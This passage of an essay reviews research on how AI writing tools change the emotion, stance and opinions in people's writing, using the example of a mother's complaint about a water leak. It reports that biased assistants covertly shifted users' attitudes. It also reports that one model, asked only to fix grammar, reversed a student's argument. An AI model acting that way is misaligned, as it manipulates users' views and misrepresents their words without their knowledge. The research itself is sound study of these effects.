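### Calmer but more opinionated

The largest experiment on rewording found that AI help made people seem slightly less angry but more extreme. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved.

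| How the writer seemed | Change with AI help, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |

The models slightly reduced anger but also added hope, so the result wasn't exactly neutral. The effects were larger when the person had written less. Across 20 ratings, the average change was about 10 points when the model had only a number or bullet points to work from, and 5 or 6 when it had the full paragraph. The mother has already written her comment, so a tool would probably change what she expresses less than if she asked it to write the comment from scratch.

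Other research suggests that AI polishing removes hostility much more than emotion. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four fairly small, freely downloadable language models polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and emotional intensity. They then checked how well software could still rank the messages in the order of the human ratings.

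When Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, the software kept 93% of its accuracy for emotional intensity but only 67% for politeness and 42% for toxicity. Llama deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. Qwen3-14B made far fewer changes, and the software kept at least 94% of its accuracy on every social quality tested.

This looks like good news for defenders of apt anger, who want people to stop insulting each other without hiding how they feel, but removing an insult can also remove an accusation. In one of Chen and Chen's examples, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The edit removed both the insult and the claim that a person would be responsible. A similar edit could turn the mother's "They knew about that leak for two years" into "The leak went unaddressed for two years", which no longer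 accuses the company of knowing. Measures of toxicity and emotional intensity don't capture that loss. Chen and Chen also used software rather than human readers to assess the text, so people might notice anger or blame that it missed.

Even a single product can make emotional language weaker or stronger. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) gives examples of Apple's tools rewording short statements. The professional setting changed "I am feeling grouchy" to "I am experiencing a state of discontent", but it changed "anger" at the end of a phone call to "intense anger".

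Repeated rewriting may do more damage. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read two emotional social media posts, either in the original or after a long chain of AI systems had passed them along. Those who read the relayed versions found the feelings less genuine and felt less connected to the writer. That is an extreme test, but an ordinary comment can also pass through two AI systems if one assistant polishes it and another summarizes it for an official.

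### Do AI tools make people sit on the fence?

The best-known evidence that AI makes people's writing more neutral comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026). They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who used the model heavily than among those who wrote without it.

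That figure is a relative increase, and it doesn't show that AI caused the neutrality. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but people decided for themselves how much to use it. Of the 55 with access, 28 wrote most of their essay themselves. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let the model write their essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem but dilute the effect. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

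Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme, which appears to contradict this. The results may differ because their writers gave the model an opinion to express, while Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could simply give it the question. A model's answer to whether money leads to happiness will probably be that it depends. If so, AI tools are more likely to weaken the stance of people who haven't yet said what they think than that of someone like the mother, who has.

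Abdulhai and colleagues also studied editing, using 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three commercial models. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60%, making the essays less personal. But they also used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones, while the students' own revisions barely changed either. Word counts don't measure how much emotion a reader would notice, but these give no evidence that AI editing removes emotion from text.

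The edits tended to move essays towards supporting self-driving cars rather than towards neutrality. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" because the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and made the conclusion sound more certain by dropping "perhaps".

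### When the assistant has an opinion

Writing tools can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to argue for one side.

The suggestions roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Laziness can't fully explain the change in what people wrote, because even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts leaned towards the assistant's side. Few people noticed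 the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

In two later experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even among people who accepted no suggestions. Warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift.

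Both teams gave their assistants a side to argue. A noncommittal assistant might make people more noncommittal in the same way, or it might influence them less, because "there are many perspectives" gives a writer little to adopt. The experiments are clearer evidence that whoever sets an assistant's instructions can influence users' opinions without the users noticing.

### Do people copy the tone?

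The most relevant experiments on imitation used smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps suggest. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text. They randomly assigned who saw suggestions from Google's system. Smart replies made up about 14% of the messages.

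The suggested smart replies tended to be cheerful, and using them made people's messages more positive. The cheerfulness also seemed to spread. When one person used more smart replies, the other wrote more positively, even in messages they typed themselves. Simply seeing the suggestions had no clear effect on what people typed.

People also rated partners who used more smart replies as more cooperative. But the more they suspected a partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative they thought that partner was, and their suspicions were only weakly related to actual use. Someone who writes every word herself can therefore seem less cooperative because her partner wrongly suspects her of using AI.

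A second experiment with 291 pairs gives less support for imitation. The researchers offered people positive smart replies, negative ones, Google's usual ones or none. Conversations with negative smart replies were more negative than those with positive or Google ones, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers analysed only what people had typed themselves. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that an earlier study by Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that the positive slant of smart replies didn't carry over into messages people composed themselves. People may therefore imitate a partner's cheerfulness, but this is uncertain, and none of these experiments tested whether people copy a flat tone.

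People do adapt to chatbots in other ways. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that people matched ChatGPT's style about as much as they match another person's. ChatGPT matched its users' style much more. The analysis covered features such as function words (small grammatical words like "the" and "of"), not anger or warmth.

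Some AI vocabulary seems to have spread beyond chats. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", rose abruptly after its release. The researchers estimated how usage would have changed without ChatGPT and attributed the rise to it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also reports increases in unscripted speech, but calls AI influence only "a plausible possibility". People can use these words while expressing strong emotion, so the increases are poor evidence that their speech has become more neutral.

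*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) also provides direct evidence that people can learn from an AI without imitating it wholesale. After people practised supportive conversation with an AI coach, their own replies didn't become significantly more alike or take on the templates typical of AI empathy. On a measure of how much replies differed from each other, the AI models scored about 0.2 and people between 0.35 and 0.49.

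### Do calm replies crowd out anger?

No published experiment appears to have filled a heated thread with neutral AI replies and measured whether angry people held back. Such an experiment would need to measure participants' anger as well as record their posts, since people might go quiet because they had calmed down or because they had given up.

The most closely related group experiment is evidence against crowding out. In Chakraborty and colleagues' Thanksgiving discussions, AI agents could write up to about a third of the comments, yet the students' own comments were more varied than in discussions without AI. The average similarity of the students' comments was 0.40 without AI and about 0.30 with it, where a lower score means a wider range of ideas. But there were only three threads with AI and three without, and sharing varied holiday memories is very different from being willing to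 accuse a company of poisoning children.

The Facebook experiment, in which people who saw fewer emotional posts became very slightly less expressive, gives a little support to the opposite view.

Platform data can't answer this question either. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used detection software to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing. Among people with at least two posts, the fifth who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used it least.

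This isn't necessarily a sign that AI makes public discussion blander, because people who use AI to promote their business may never have wanted to discuss politics on LinkedIn. Among posts by the same author, those with more AI writing were less positive, but only by 0.4% of a standard deviation for each 0.1 rise in the AI score, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't test the central claim about crowding out, that one person's AI posts affect what other people write.

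### People who might otherwise say nothing

Writing tools may also bring in people who would have stayed out of a debate. Two of the tools Møller and colleagues tested made people more willing to join discussions. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually unconfident, but by only 2.6 for those who already seemed very confident. With AI's help, a resident who writes poorly might accuse the company of hiding the leak when she would otherwise have said nothing. Her comment may sound less angry than she feels, but it still adds an accusation to the thread.

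AI assistance may also make writers more effective. In follow-up experiments, Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers slightly more with real money, and that AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' opinions slightly more. The LinkedIn data are weaker evidence that AI increases participation. People whose AI use rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period studied, but those whose AI use fell also posted 4.5% more often. Some of the increase may therefore reflect busy periods rather than help from AI.

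Writers can usually get passionate text by asking for it, and Hohenstein and colleagues' negative suggestions show that an operator can supply unhappy wording as easily as cheerful wording. Asking a model to preserve a draft's existing feeling is less reliable. When Chen and Chen told models to keep the writer's exact tone, one did so by changing almost nothing and another didn't follow the instruction. Röttger and colleagues told models to preserve the writer's political stance, but this didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration.

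They had more success when software generated several drafts and picked the one predicted to match the writer's stance best. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers preferred the AI version to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that wants people to like its writing tool therefore has a reason not to make it more faithful to the writer's stance.

### Choosing calm and having it imposed

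The mother may have good reasons to choose calmer words. She could send a measured letter to the water regulator and post the furious version for her neighbours. People in Argyle and colleagues' gun-control conversations could also reject the suggested rewordings.

*From Notepad AI to Social Media* (Hasan, Soumik and Shahid, 2026) proposes a writing assistant that would turn aggressive comments into "softer, more neutral" ones while preserving their meaning. The paper presents this as an alternative to censorship, and it could be one if writers were free to refuse the changes. But the tool is meant to reduce emotional intensity as well as attacks on people's identity. If a platform applied it automatically, the neighbours would read words the mother hadn't chosen as if they were hers, which wouldn't happen if the platform silenced her by deleting her comment.

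Many real cases will fall between a free choice and an imposed one. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study generally disliked the idea of AI distorting their political opinions or emotions. Yet they edited the AI paragraphs only 23% of the time and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases, often saying that the AI version expressed their opinion better. In a follow-up, warning writers about the distortions changed neither how often they edited the AI paragraphs nor how often they preferred them. An "Improve" button could therefore make a great many comments milder even if using it were optional.

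A platform could make the choice more meaningful by showing the two versions side by side and marking any accusation or anger the tool removed. It could also offer a lighter edit, which might cut the threat from the comment by the man who hoped the manager's children would get sick but keep his fear about the water. The same option might correct the mother's spelling and leave "They knew" unchanged.
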